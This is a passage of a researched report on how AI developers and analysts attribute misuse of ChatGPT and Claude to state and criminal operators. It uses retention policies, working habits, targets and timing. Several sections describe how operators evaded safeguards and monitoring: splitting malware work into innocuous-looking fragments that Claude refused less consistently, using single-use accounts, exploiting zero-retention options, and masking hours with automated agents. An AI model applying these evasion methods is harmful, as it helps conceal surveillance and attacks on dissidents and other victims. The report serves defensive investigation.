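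The evidence linking the users to Rybar itself was better. Rybar's channels and website published some of the output, and the main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients.

### Chinese cases at OpenAI

In the February 2026 case that OpenAI calls "Cyber Special Operations", a user tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Investigators could not match generated text to posts online, because the posts they found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" but did not explain how it had identified the person. Most of its published evidence comes from status reports that the user asked ChatGPT to polish. One claimed that 300 operators were working on influence operations in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

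The investigators compared claims in the reports with what they could find in public:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found | Value as support |
|---|---|---|
| The operation launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | A small number of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October 2025 | Strong, because few outsiders would have known of it |
| Operators created fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts posing as the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Moderate, because anyone could have found them |
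| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America coverage of the hoax, and an X account that posted an obituary in August 2023 | Weaker, because the press had already covered it |
| Mass complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | A restriction on the account | Weak on the cause, because only X can see the complaints |

The hashtag is the best of these because it was rare and only just appearing online when the user's report named it at the end of October. One YouTube channel that used it had no more than four views on any of its videos. The user therefore almost certainly had inside knowledge of the operation.

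The user's reports recorded failures that someone inventing a programme to impress a boss would probably have left out. The user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and that fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. The tactics also resembled those in a 2023 US Justice Department case against Chinese police officers. However, the user might still have been exaggerating the programme for superiors, and inside knowledge doesn't identify an employer. OpenAI said that it could neither prove nor disprove all the user's claims, since some concerned offline events and checking others required records that only the social media platforms hold.

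The evidence was thinner for the two campaigns on American AI debates that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. The group that campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI placed at a technology company, asked for comments in English and Chinese in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Its members also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which are the most detailed published evidence of how they operated.

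The published evidence includes no comparable reports from the other group, which OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs". Its users asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. These requests suggest a connection to public security work, since a propagandist writing about US tariffs has no obvious need for a traffic assessment. However, a company selling monitoring services to the police might make the same requests. One user called the group's social media accounts a "water army", but this is a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded only that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests.

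OpenAI also reported that this group told ChatGPT to draw political cartoons showing only President Trump, without the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, or any imagery of China. The instruction is consistent with an attempt to hide a Chinese origin, or with caution about caricaturing Xi. But anyone requesting a cartoon about Trump might want him alone in it, and OpenAI did not list the instruction among its reasons for linking the group to China.

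### Who may read the conversations

Developers have this evidence because they can store and read what users write, even when those users have done nothing wrong. Their policies limit how long they keep conversations and who may look at them.

Anthropic stores conversations on its consumer plans. If its automated filters flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. It may also keep chats longer where necessary to combat violations.

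Business customers can sometimes buy "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted this option for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, because patterns such as state-sponsored espionage become visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A tamper-proof log records each access.

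The 30-day rule has exceptions. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention on the Fable models for internal business use, until a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. That system can store monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and the customer's own staff would review flagged activity, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. The rule also doesn't cover the models behind most of the known cases. Apart from one case of copying Claude's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, on which eligible customers can still have zero retention.

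OpenAI keeps monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the logs to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their prompts and answers excluded from these logs. OpenAI can withdraw this exclusion for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which could warn an operator that an investigation has begun.

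OpenAI is also trying to detect misuse without reading the text. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests and send the company only the category and severity of an alert. After an alert, staff can see the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it.

An alert may be enough to justify a ban, but it contains almost none of the evidence described above. The developer would still have account and usage records, but it would not know that the prompts were in Persian or that a document had a ministry's name in its footer. It would also have no output to compare with published articles. A customer whose access codes were stolen can investigate and has good reason to help, but if the customer is running the operation, only the suspects can read the evidence. The approval process should exclude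 most hackers, but a working advertising or technology company, like those behind several influence operations, might find it easier to pass.

Even the default 30-day retention limit can remove useful evidence. Developers keep requests longer if filters flag them as dangerous, but people often reveal their employer in harmless requests, such as a question about tax or a report for a manager. If an investigation starts two months later, the developer may still have the flagged prompts for an attack on a dissident but not the unflagged memo that named the office behind it.

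Operators can avoid leaving any records with the developer by running an openly available model on their own computers. The "Cyber Special Operations" user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI learned of this only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the monthly report.

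## Working methods and tools

An operator who hides their location and never mentions an employer still settles into routines, as people do when they do the same job every day. Some save their instructions in a file and load it in every session. Others write a program that sends the model the same request hundreds of times. Investigators can search for these routines on other accounts, including accounts that share no network address, payment card or phone number with the original account. Security reports call these working methods tradecraft or TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures).

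### Habits specific enough to search for

The most useful habits for linking accounts are those the task doesn't require. The fake-news operator in Gaibandha used a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts in every batch. Anyone producing fake news in bulk needs headlines, but they don't have to request 15 at a time. Another account that sends requests in that format very probably belongs to the same person, or to someone who has the script.

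Other operators in Anthropic's September report left equally specific traces. The campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood used an AI persona called "Deadshot", whose instruction file repeated the same mission statement across hundreds of sessions. LKM Company's prompts specified a fixed data structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. The espionage group in Changsha wrote a custom skill (a saved package of instructions that an AI agent loads for a recurring task) to decrypt the built-in software of network devices. The Russian drone team used the project name "DronDoc", which is unusual enough to serve as a search term.

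Operators occasionally describe their own working methods. In a likely Chinese influence operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", users had ChatGPT draft a performance review that described how they had set up and maintained their social media accounts. The accounts' behaviour closely matched the description, which suggests that the ChatGPT users ran the accounts or worked with the people who did, rather than merely supplying text to strangers.

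Working habits can help link an account to an operator, but that operator may work for several clients. One Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Finding that template on a new account would suggest the same marketer but would not reveal who was paying. The match might not identify the marketer either, because agencies in Kenya often pay local influencers for such work and a template could circulate among them.

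Some habits are common because AI developers' safeguards encourage them. An Iranian operator whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006 spread the development of surveillance malware over 16 single-user organisations on free accounts, and broke it into requests that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused the fragments less consistently. The rocket engineers in Yemen also split up their work to hide its purpose. Anyone whose requests are repeatedly refused may learn to do this, so the habit is poor evidence that two accounts are connected. Fragments from both accounts that fit together into one program are much better evidence.

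### One small step per account

In the "ScopeCreep" case, which OpenAI published in June 2025, a Russian-speaking malware developer took splitting work across accounts to an extreme, abandoning each ChatGPT account after one conversation about one small improvement. No single account contained much evidence. For example, one request concerned security certificate errors, and another concerned an alert that was failing to reach a Telegram channel.

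A developer who changes accounts still has to bring the code along. All the conversations concerned the same Windows program, which stole passwords and was disguised as Crosshair-X, an aiming tool for video gamers. It had some unusual features, such as sending encrypted web traffic through port 80, which normally carries unencrypted traffic. Trouble with certificates and alerts sent through Telegram are common, but few unrelated programs would combine all of these details.

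OpenAI said it found the activity through its large-scale detection of cyber abuse, but did not explain how it connected the accounts. Overlapping code would be an obvious way to link them. The precautions may also have made the accounts stand out, since each was used once to discuss half-finished malware and never again.

From this evidence, OpenAI could treat the accounts as one cluster and describe the operator as Russian-speaking, but it did not name a person, an organisation or a government. It considered the malware's capabilities "not particularly novel", so those capabilities did little to narrow the list of possible operators.

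Habits can also help investigators recognise an operator who returns after a ban. OpenAI used technical and behavioural indicators to conclude that the operators of a campaign tied to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, had probably tried to return several times. But operators can change their habits. STORM-2035, a likely Iranian operation, produced material for X, Instagram and websites before OpenAI banned it in August 2024. When it returned, it kept its lines of work more separate and posted its public comments only on X, so a search for the earlier combination of platforms would have missed it.

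### A shared playbook without shared infrastructure

Working methods mattered most for attribution in GTG-84006, an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran despite finding no shared account infrastructure or visible coordination among the users. One user impersonated a real activist by having Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts.

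The users shared an AI agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. Each Viktor workspace had its own long-term memory files. Over time, users added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing social media accounts, and ways to avoid detection to these files. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing every session. Anthropic found that all the workspaces followed the same playbook.

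The shared playbook is stronger evidence of a connection than the shared platform. If anyone could subscribe to the platform, sharing it would prove little, because unrelated groups could both use it. Two independent groups would be much less likely to arrive at the same detailed rules. But sympathisers can copy rules from one another, and one user had loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The playbook therefore points to a common source, but it does not show that the users knew each other or took orders from the same person.

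Other evidence also connected them to the organisation. Some of them worked at its media outlets, and they often mentioned its leadership and repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". Their work also went through correctors, managers and an approval committee, a process that volunteers who had merely copied a file would have no reason to follow. Anthropic thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the organisation had.

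Threat groups can be connected even if they work differently. Two Iranian surveillance units both built tools for the Arman case-management system, but one used Claude mainly for analysis and producing content, while the other used it for engineering. Investigators who grouped accounts only by working methods would have treated the units as unrelated.

### Why sophistication is weaker evidence than before

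Analysts have also used an operation's sophistication to infer who ran it. Custom malware, newly discovered software flaws and dozens of simultaneous victims used to require a team of specialists, so analysts took them as signs of a state or a rich criminal gang. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

Technical skill is now weaker evidence of who is behind an account, because models do much of the skilled work. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone with stolen API keys, tracked 42 targets, broke into at least 14 of them, and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. In Changsha, a group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search network devices for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. A few years ago, either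 record would have suggested a well-funded team. Similarities between two programs are also weaker evidence if a model wrote both, because the common style may be the model's.

Attackers also share tools. In November 2025, Anthropic described how the suspected state-sponsored campaign GTG-1002 had AI agents carry out most steps of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this method in every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can download PentAGI, a public framework that provides many of the same capabilities. Both the hacktivist and a Russian-speaking criminal group used frameworks of this kind. Two attacks that use the same framework may follow the same steps even if the attackers have no connection to each other.

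As a result, criminals and state operators now work alike. Anthropic saw similar methods in the hacktivist's campaign, in data thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, and in the espionage of GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic considers intent the main remaining difference between state and criminal attackers, but investigators can only infer intent from whom an operator attacks and what happens to the stolen data.

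Automation has also made the size of an operation less informative for attribution. One Chinese briefing operation produced 15 to more than 30 articles a day, which Anthropic thought suggested a bureaucracy, but the operator had automated the process. A lone operator in Bangladesh used automation to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories.

Anthropic still relies partly on the older reasoning. In its September report, it attributes "state-grade tradecraft" to a user in China who was researching directed-energy weapons, based on the breadth and sophistication of the research. The user applied formal methods of intelligence analysis, ranked sources by credibility and produced appendices of about 45 pages. A capable model can do all of this on request. The user also claimed to edit an internal defence publication, which is more specific evidence of a state connection, although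 the claim could be false.

### Techniques that hundreds of accounts share

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) measured how common particular techniques are among attackers who use Claude. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those whose activity they knew in enough detail. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public, numbered catalogue of known attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

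The study was designed to rank accounts by risk and did not test whether techniques can distinguish one group from another. But its frequencies can be used to estimate how strongly a match supports an attribution. The last column below gives this estimate, assuming that the suspected group always uses the technique and that the 832 accounts are typical of the alternatives.

| What the user did with AI | Share of accounts | Most that a match can multiply the odds |
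|---|---|---|
| Developed malware or other attack tools | 69% | 1.4 times |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% | 1.5 times |
| Collected data from a compromised computer | 55.9% | 1.8 times |
| Weakened or disabled security software | 54.9% | 1.8 times |
| Moved between machines inside a network | 6.5% | 15 times |

Suppose investigators initially estimate a 1% chance that an account belongs to a certain group. Learning that the user develops attack tools raises the chance to only about 1.4%. Learning that the user moves between machines inside a network raises it to about 13%, which is useful as a lead but far too low to identify the group.

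Combining the common techniques doesn't help much. If the first four in the table were independent, about 14% of the accounts (114) would show all four by chance. The true number is probably higher, because people who write malware usually want to disguise it too.

Other general features are just as uninformative. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 had the highest possible risk score but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out for how its agents chained the techniques together, which the catalogue has no number for.

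The catalogue also leaves out many habits that help identify operators. The ScopeCreep developer and a ransomware gang would get the same number for malware development, and the catalogue would not record that the ScopeCreep developer changed accounts after every conversation. Investigators who reduce a case to a list of techniques may therefore lose their best evidence.

### Tests of automated attribution

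Several research teams have tried to automate attribution. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that takes a structured list of an attack's techniques, malware, tools, network indicators and dates. It searches a library of threat reports for similar cases, and a language model then names the most likely group and explains the choice.

Rani and Shukla collected 2,229 reports by security companies. They put 2,199 in the library and kept 30 for testing, selected by date so that the models would not have seen them in training. They also switched off web search so that the system couldn't look up the answers. The system had more than 150 possible groups to choose from.

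GPT-4o identified the right group most often, in 19 of the 30 cases (63%), and had the right group among its top two guesses in 22 (73%). It identified the right country in 26 cases (87%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the right country in 25 cases with one guess and in all 30 with two. Countries are much easier to identify than groups because far fewer of them are plausible answers.

Picking the right group out of 150 nearly two-thirds of the time is far better than chance. But with only 30 cases, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 78%. Rani and Shukla also scored generously, using pass@3, which counts a case as correct if any of three attempts succeeds.

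In the two errors described in detail, the system confused groups from the same country. It mistook APT28 for APT29, both Russian, and the Lazarus Group for Kimsuky, both North Korean. Its argument for APT29 cited phishing, stolen accounts and government targets, which would fit either group. In both cases its second guess was correct, so the system may be more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

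The inputs also contained a lot of work that human analysts had already done. In one example, the system correctly attributed an attack on Indian targets to APT36, a group associated with Pakistan. The input named Crimson RAT, malware that the system treated as a hallmark of APT36. An AI developer looking at prompts will often have no malware name to work with.

Software can also make mistakes when compiling the list of techniques. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on material from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, including 1,565 technique labels that experts had assigned. At most 35% of the techniques a model listed were correct, and no model found more than 23% of those the experts had identified. GPT-4o, which Rani and Shukla used to prepare their test cases, scored 28% and 23% on these measures. The models were better at explaining how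 an attack had happened than at describing who was behind it.

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang et al., 2025) reports a broader test of 15 models, some general-purpose and some specialised in security, on tasks from four existing benchmarks and from real threat databases. Accuracy at linking evidence to a known attacker ranged from 41% to 89%. The best scores were lower for attributing a whole campaign (71%) and for profiling language and style (64%).

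The models often treated widely available tools as signs of a particular attacker, or relied on indicators that several campaigns had reused. They also had trouble with conflicting reports and unfamiliar threats. In 2023, for example, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The automated analysis attributed the attacks to a group called Silence because of malware called Truebot, but later evidence implicated only Cl0p, a different gang.

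Meng and colleagues reduced such errors by changing details that they thought should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and combining the model's answers across versions. This raised accuracy in linking evidence to attackers by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Human investigators could use the same check, but many would object to ignoring the victim's industry. An operator's choice of targets can be evidence of whom they work for.

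### Why new cases are harder

Tests on published cases may overstate how accurately software attributes new ones. Security companies are more likely to publish an attribution when the evidence is clear, so the hardest cases rarely become test questions. In the published reports, analysts have also already selected the relevant details and left out much of the noise. The "correct" answer is usually the company's own conclusion, so software that repeats a company's mistake is marked correct.

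AURA chooses from a list of known groups, but a new case may also involve an operator whom nobody has tracked before. A system that always names a group, and is right 63% of the time when the operator is on its list, would be right only about 32% of the time overall if half of all new cases involved unlisted operators. It would need to detect when no known group fits, which is a different task from choosing the best match.

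Newer models will probably misread the evidence less often. But the past cases they draw on will still be mostly attacks that people planned and coded themselves, and a group's old habits may be a poor guide to its identity once a model does the planning and coding.

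## Targets and working hours

An AI model can give operators new techniques, but it doesn't change what their employers want to know or when they work. Investigators therefore also examine an operator's targets, which can suggest who would want the results, and working hours, which can suggest where the operator lives.

### Who would want the information

Investigators ask who would want the information an operator is collecting and who could use it. A target is better evidence when few governments, companies or individuals fit both descriptions.

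In 2014, the security company FireEye published *APT28*, a report on a hacking group that it believed the Russian government sponsored. The group's probable targets included the Norwegian army, the Chilean military, the Pakistani navy and the Mexican government. FireEye gave these little weight because they would interest many governments. It relied on targets that fewer governments would care about: Georgia and the rest of the Caucasus, Eastern European governments and militaries, and NATO and other European security bodies. For example, one of the group's domains imitated the Kavkaz Center, a Chechen news site. Russia's foreign minister had twice complained that a Swedish company hosted the real site, and few other governments would have had an interest in it.

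A combination of targets can further narrow down who is behind the accounts, as it did in GTG-14020, where users had Claude compile dossiers on religious figures. The targets were senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and Tibetan Buddhist civil society, and Falun Gong and its media. A journalist or historian might research one of these groups, but it is much harder to think of a private reason to follow all four every day. Anthropic found that the list "mapped precisely" onto the priorities of the Chinese bodies that manage religious affairs and co-opt or pressure religious groups.

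The information collected also suggested how someone meant to use it. The users gathered birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, along with floor plans and structural diagrams of places of worship. Some targets were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. A security service might need such personal details and floor plans, but a scholar of religion rarely would.

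The targets also add credibility to one user's claim to be an information security officer for the Chinese state, since the state would want these dossiers. But information security officers normally protect computer systems and have no obvious reason to study cardinals. Anthropic linked the accounts to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government but did not name an agency. The targets could not have identified the agency, because several Chinese agencies monitor the same communities.

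Sometimes only one government could use the information an operator collects. In the operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, the operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. A threat against those relatives is credible only from someone who can get the Chinese security services to act on it. Even so, Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor. The targets were good evidence of who would use the results, but much weaker evidence of who employed the operator.

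### Others who choose the same targets

A contractor's targets will match its client's. In the Uyghur case, the evidence that a contractor was involved came from other work on the account, including bids and brochures for selling surveillance platforms to Chinese government bureaus.

Volunteers and freelancers can also take their government's side without working for it. The Russian drone team used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes and trained its software to treat Russian equipment as friendly, but Anthropic still judged that the team was not a state entity.

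A government and its enemies may be interested in the same people. One operation compiled profiles of people inside Iran and sorted them by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled movement that opposes Iran's government, though Iran's security services would want such a list too. The surveillance vendor S2T, or someone working for it, used another account to classify Iranians abroad as supporters or opponents of their government. S2T's customers were probably in the Arab Gulf states.

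Criminals and activists steal much of what spies want. The Russian espionage operator GTG-20006 copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology company. How the attackers used the data was more informative, because an intelligence service would usually keep such a theft quiet. The criminals put the stolen data on a public website to force the victim to pay. The French-speaking hacktivist broke into political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which are common targets of espionage, but then built a dark-web service where anyone could look up a political movement's supporters by name.

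Inferring who is behind an operation from who benefits is also risky. The fake news from Gaibandha favoured the Awami League, a Bangladeshi party that had lost power, and some of it suited India's interests. Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state had directed or funded the operation.

An operator may also compromise a victim only to reach someone else. GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels so it could reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Without knowing that purpose, an analyst might mistake the operator for an ordinary criminal.

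### Targets outside the developer's view

An AI developer sees only the targets that an operator brings to its service, which may not be typical. An operator might use Claude only for targets whose languages its team can't read. The targets the developer sees can also change over time. A Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the project. An investigator who stopped reading before the change would have missed the clearest evidence of the software's purpose. The researcher also connected the software to a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see any other scenarios.

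The model's developer may not know who chose an account's targets. An Iranian operator, GTG-30004, used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list. The list might have come from a superior, a client or an earlier data leak.

### How timing analysis works

People tend to work during the day and rest at weekends, so records of when an account was active can help to locate its user. Investigators typically proceed as follows:

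1. They collect the times of actions that a person probably took, such as logins and typed prompts, and convert them all to UTC, the world's reference time.
2. They group the actions into sessions, because 200 prompts in one afternoon are evidence of only one afternoon's work.
3. They plot the sessions by hour and by day of the week.
4. They shift the plot to each of the world's time zones and look for a plausible office day, with a start in the morning, a dip at lunch and little activity at weekends.
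5. They list the countries in the zones that fit, and check whether the quiet days match any country's public holidays.

The method is useful to AI developers because a VPN hides a user's location but not the time of a prompt, which the developer records on its own clock. Malware investigators, by contrast, often have to rely on the compile time, which is when the programmer turned the code into a working file. The programmer's own computer records that time, so the programmer can falsify it by changing the clock.

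### The APT1 and APT28 counts

Security companies used timing as evidence of who was behind an attack long before anyone hacked with AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *For Chinese hackers it's all in a workday* (2013) described attacks on the *New York Times* by a Chinese group called APT12 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a common label for groups that conduct long-running espionage). The hackers usually started at about 8 a.m. Beijing time and worked a standard day. Experts took such hours as a sign that hackers were paid professionals rather than patriotic hobbyists, who would be more likely to hack in the evenings.

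The best-known counts are for APT1, a group that the security company Mandiant linked to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) covered 1,905 logins to the group's relay computers over two years, but did not analyse their times. FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published that analysis in May 2014, after the US Justice Department indicted five members of the unit. Security Affairs' *FireEye-Mandiant data confirms DOJ’s Findings on APT1* gives the figures. The last column below shows the figures expected if the logins had been spread evenly over the week.

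| When the logins occurred, in Chinese time | Share of logins | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 97.5% | 71% |
| 8 a.m. to noon, or 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 75% | 33% |
| 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 15% | 13% |
| 7 a.m. to midnight | 98.8% | 71% |

The 98.8% figure is weak evidence for a particular time zone, since a 17-hour window would cover most people's waking hours in several neighbouring zones. The midday lull is more useful because Chinese government offices commonly close for two hours from noon. The same logins from Seoul or Tokyo, an hour ahead, would imply a two-hour lunch starting at 1 p.m.

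The Justice Department had found the same pattern in different records. Its charts showed when members of the unit changed the internet addresses behind their domain names between 2008 and 2013. The changes peaked at about 8 a.m. Shanghai time, dropped for roughly two hours at lunchtime, rose again from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., and almost stopped at weekends. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*, FireEye concluded that APT1 was either working Chinese office hours or "intentionally going to painstaking lengths to look like" it was. Keeping up the pretence for five years would have been possible but would have taken a lot of effort.

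FireEye examined the compile times of 140 APT28 malware samples made between mid-2007 and September 2014. More than 96% fell on a weekday, and more than 89% fell between 04:00 and 14:00 UTC, a ten-hour window that would contain only 42% of samples compiled at random times. That window was 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. in the UTC+4 zone, which then included Moscow and St Petersburg.

However, Tbilisi, Yerevan and Dubai were also on UTC+4. The weekday pattern makes Dubai less likely, because government offices there closed on Fridays at the time, but it doesn't distinguish Moscow from Tbilisi. The targets are much better evidence for that, since the group was trying to break into Georgia's own interior and defence ministries.

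Analysts also have to use the time zone that applied when the activity happened. Moscow was on UTC+3 in winter until 2011, so a compile time of 04:00 UTC in January 2009 was 7 a.m. there. *APT28 Malware* (McWhorter, 2014) announced FireEye's report on 27 October 2014, the day after Moscow returned to UTC+3.

### One working day in seven cities

Suppose an AI account is active from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. That is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Taipei, Singapore, Manila and Perth, and 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. in Seoul and Pyongyang, which is also a plausible office day. The hours alone rule out most of the world, but leave places as different as China and Australia.

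Public holidays can distinguish most of these places from one another. The two weeks from 28 September to 11 October 2025 were especially useful because many of their holidays fell close together.

| Place | Weekdays off | Weekend work |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1–3 and 6–8 October | Sunday 28 September and Saturday 11 October |
| Taipei | 29 September, 6 and 10 October | None expected |
| Singapore | None | None expected |
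| Manila | None | None expected |
| Perth | 29 September | None expected |
| Seoul | 3 and 6–9 October | None expected |
| Pyongyang | 6 and 10 October | Most Saturdays |

The Chinese government lengthens some holidays by making nearby weekend days working days. If the account was inactive from 1 to 8 October, its user might have been a mainland office worker or someone in Singapore on a week's leave. Activity on both 28 September and 11 October, the weekend days that became working days, would be harder to explain if the user was in Singapore. Someone who works on one weekend day in 20 would have a 1 in 400 chance of working on both.

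That figure assumes that the two days are independent, which would be wrong if the person had a deadline and was working every weekend. Investigators can check this by looking at the weekends in between and at other Chinese holidays. Employers set holiday calendars, so staff in Manila who serve a mainland client may take the client's holidays, and people who work from home may ignore the calendar altogether.

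Countries with different weekends are easier to tell apart. Tehran is only half an hour ahead of Moscow, so office hours in the two cities nearly coincide. But Iranian offices close on Fridays and open on Sundays, so a few months of records should be enough to distinguish an ordinary office in Tehran from one in Moscow.

### Working hours in "Peer Review"

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) uses timing as evidence of where AI accounts originated. The company had banned a group of accounts whose activity followed "a time pattern consistent with mainland Chinese business hours". Their users wrote in Chinese, but this partly overlaps with the timing evidence, since most people who write in Chinese live in that time zone. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China", citing behavioural patterns and other, undescribed findings. It did not publish the number of prompts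 or a chart of when they were sent, or say whether the users had stopped for Chinese holidays.

The targets fitted the same conclusion. The users were writing sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify these descriptions of the tool. If they were true, Chinese authorities were using the tool's findings, but the sales pitches suggest that the users worked for a supplier.

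OpenAI also believed that several people might have shared one of the accounts. Sharing can blur a timing pattern, because different people may use the account at different times. If the combined activity still falls within office hours, it is better evidence of a workplace, since several hobbyists would be unlikely to keep the same schedule.

### When the hours mislead

Some operators work at night because their targets are awake then. The operator who was recruiting in Syria used Claude to translate replies during live conversations, and so had to work when people there, five hours behind Beijing, were awake. Remote workers who pretend to be in the United States have to attend meetings during American working hours. A monitoring centre that runs in shifts may have no quiet hours.

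An operator may also be outside the country whose government they serve. The Russian who managed propaganda at the radio station in the Central African Republic lived in Bangui, two hours behind Moscow. Timing analysis could at best have placed that person in Bangui's time zone, which stretches from Nigeria to Angola.

The 140 APT28 samples are enough to show a preference for weekdays but far too few to test for holidays. They amount to about 19 a year, so most working days would have had no samples anyway. The APT1 logins averaged nearly four per weekday, so a week without any would have been noticeable, though the cause may still be unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that attacks sometimes stopped for two weeks at a time and that Mandiant did not know why.

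Investigators can also find a pattern in a small sample because they are looking for one. If they try 24 time zones, several starting times and different lengths of working day, some combination will probably make 15 sessions appear to fall within working hours. A safer method is to choose a time zone using half of the records and test it on the other half.

### Separating people from their agents

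AI agents weaken timing analysis because they can work while their operators sleep. In the Changsha espionage campaign, for example, 13 agents collected material on a fixed schedule. GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone present. Anthropic does not cite working hours in any of its written accounts of its September 2026 cases.

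Automated calls can easily hide an operator's working hours. Suppose an operator types 40 prompts during a nine-hour working day, while an agent makes 2,000 calls spread evenly over 24 hours. About 750 of the agent's calls will fall within those nine hours. Together with the 40 prompts, they make up 38.7% of the day's requests, compared with 37.5% if there were no human prompts, so the operator's working day would barely show on a chart of all requests.

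Other automated traffic follows the hours of the people it targets. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play fake dating partners for users in the United States, and the personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude answered those users automatically, so the message times would mostly show when Americans use dating apps. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator scheduled YouTube uploads a month or more ahead, so the publication times don't show when the operator was awake.

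Developers can distinguish automated from manual activity more easily than outsiders can, because they see the requests themselves. Calls at exact intervals, in identical formats or within a second of the previous answer are probably automated. Typing mistakes, changes of mind and irregular pauses suggest a person. In "Peer Review", OpenAI judged from the volume and variety of the requests that people were prompting by hand, which makes the match with Chinese business hours more meaningful than it would be for a script.

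To separate human activity from automated activity, investigators can look for actions that usually need a person, such as starting a new task, correcting an agent's mistake, approving a risky command or rewriting the standing instructions. GTG-20006's operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind their automated workflows, so the times of those edits would be better evidence of their working hours than the times of thousands of automated calls. Investigators can't rely only on whether a request came through the chat website or the API, because people type into programming tools that use the API, and software can control a chat window.

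Scheduled jobs can also suggest when people work. A briefing that is ready at 7:30 every morning in Beijing probably has a reader who starts work soon afterwards, but a job that runs at midnight UTC may only reflect a server's default setting. It is more useful to know when someone fixes a job that broke overnight. If the repairs repeatedly come at about 9 a.m. in one time zone, and never on the holidays of a country in that zone, the operator probably keeps office hours there, even though the agents run at all hours.

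## From a known operator to a government

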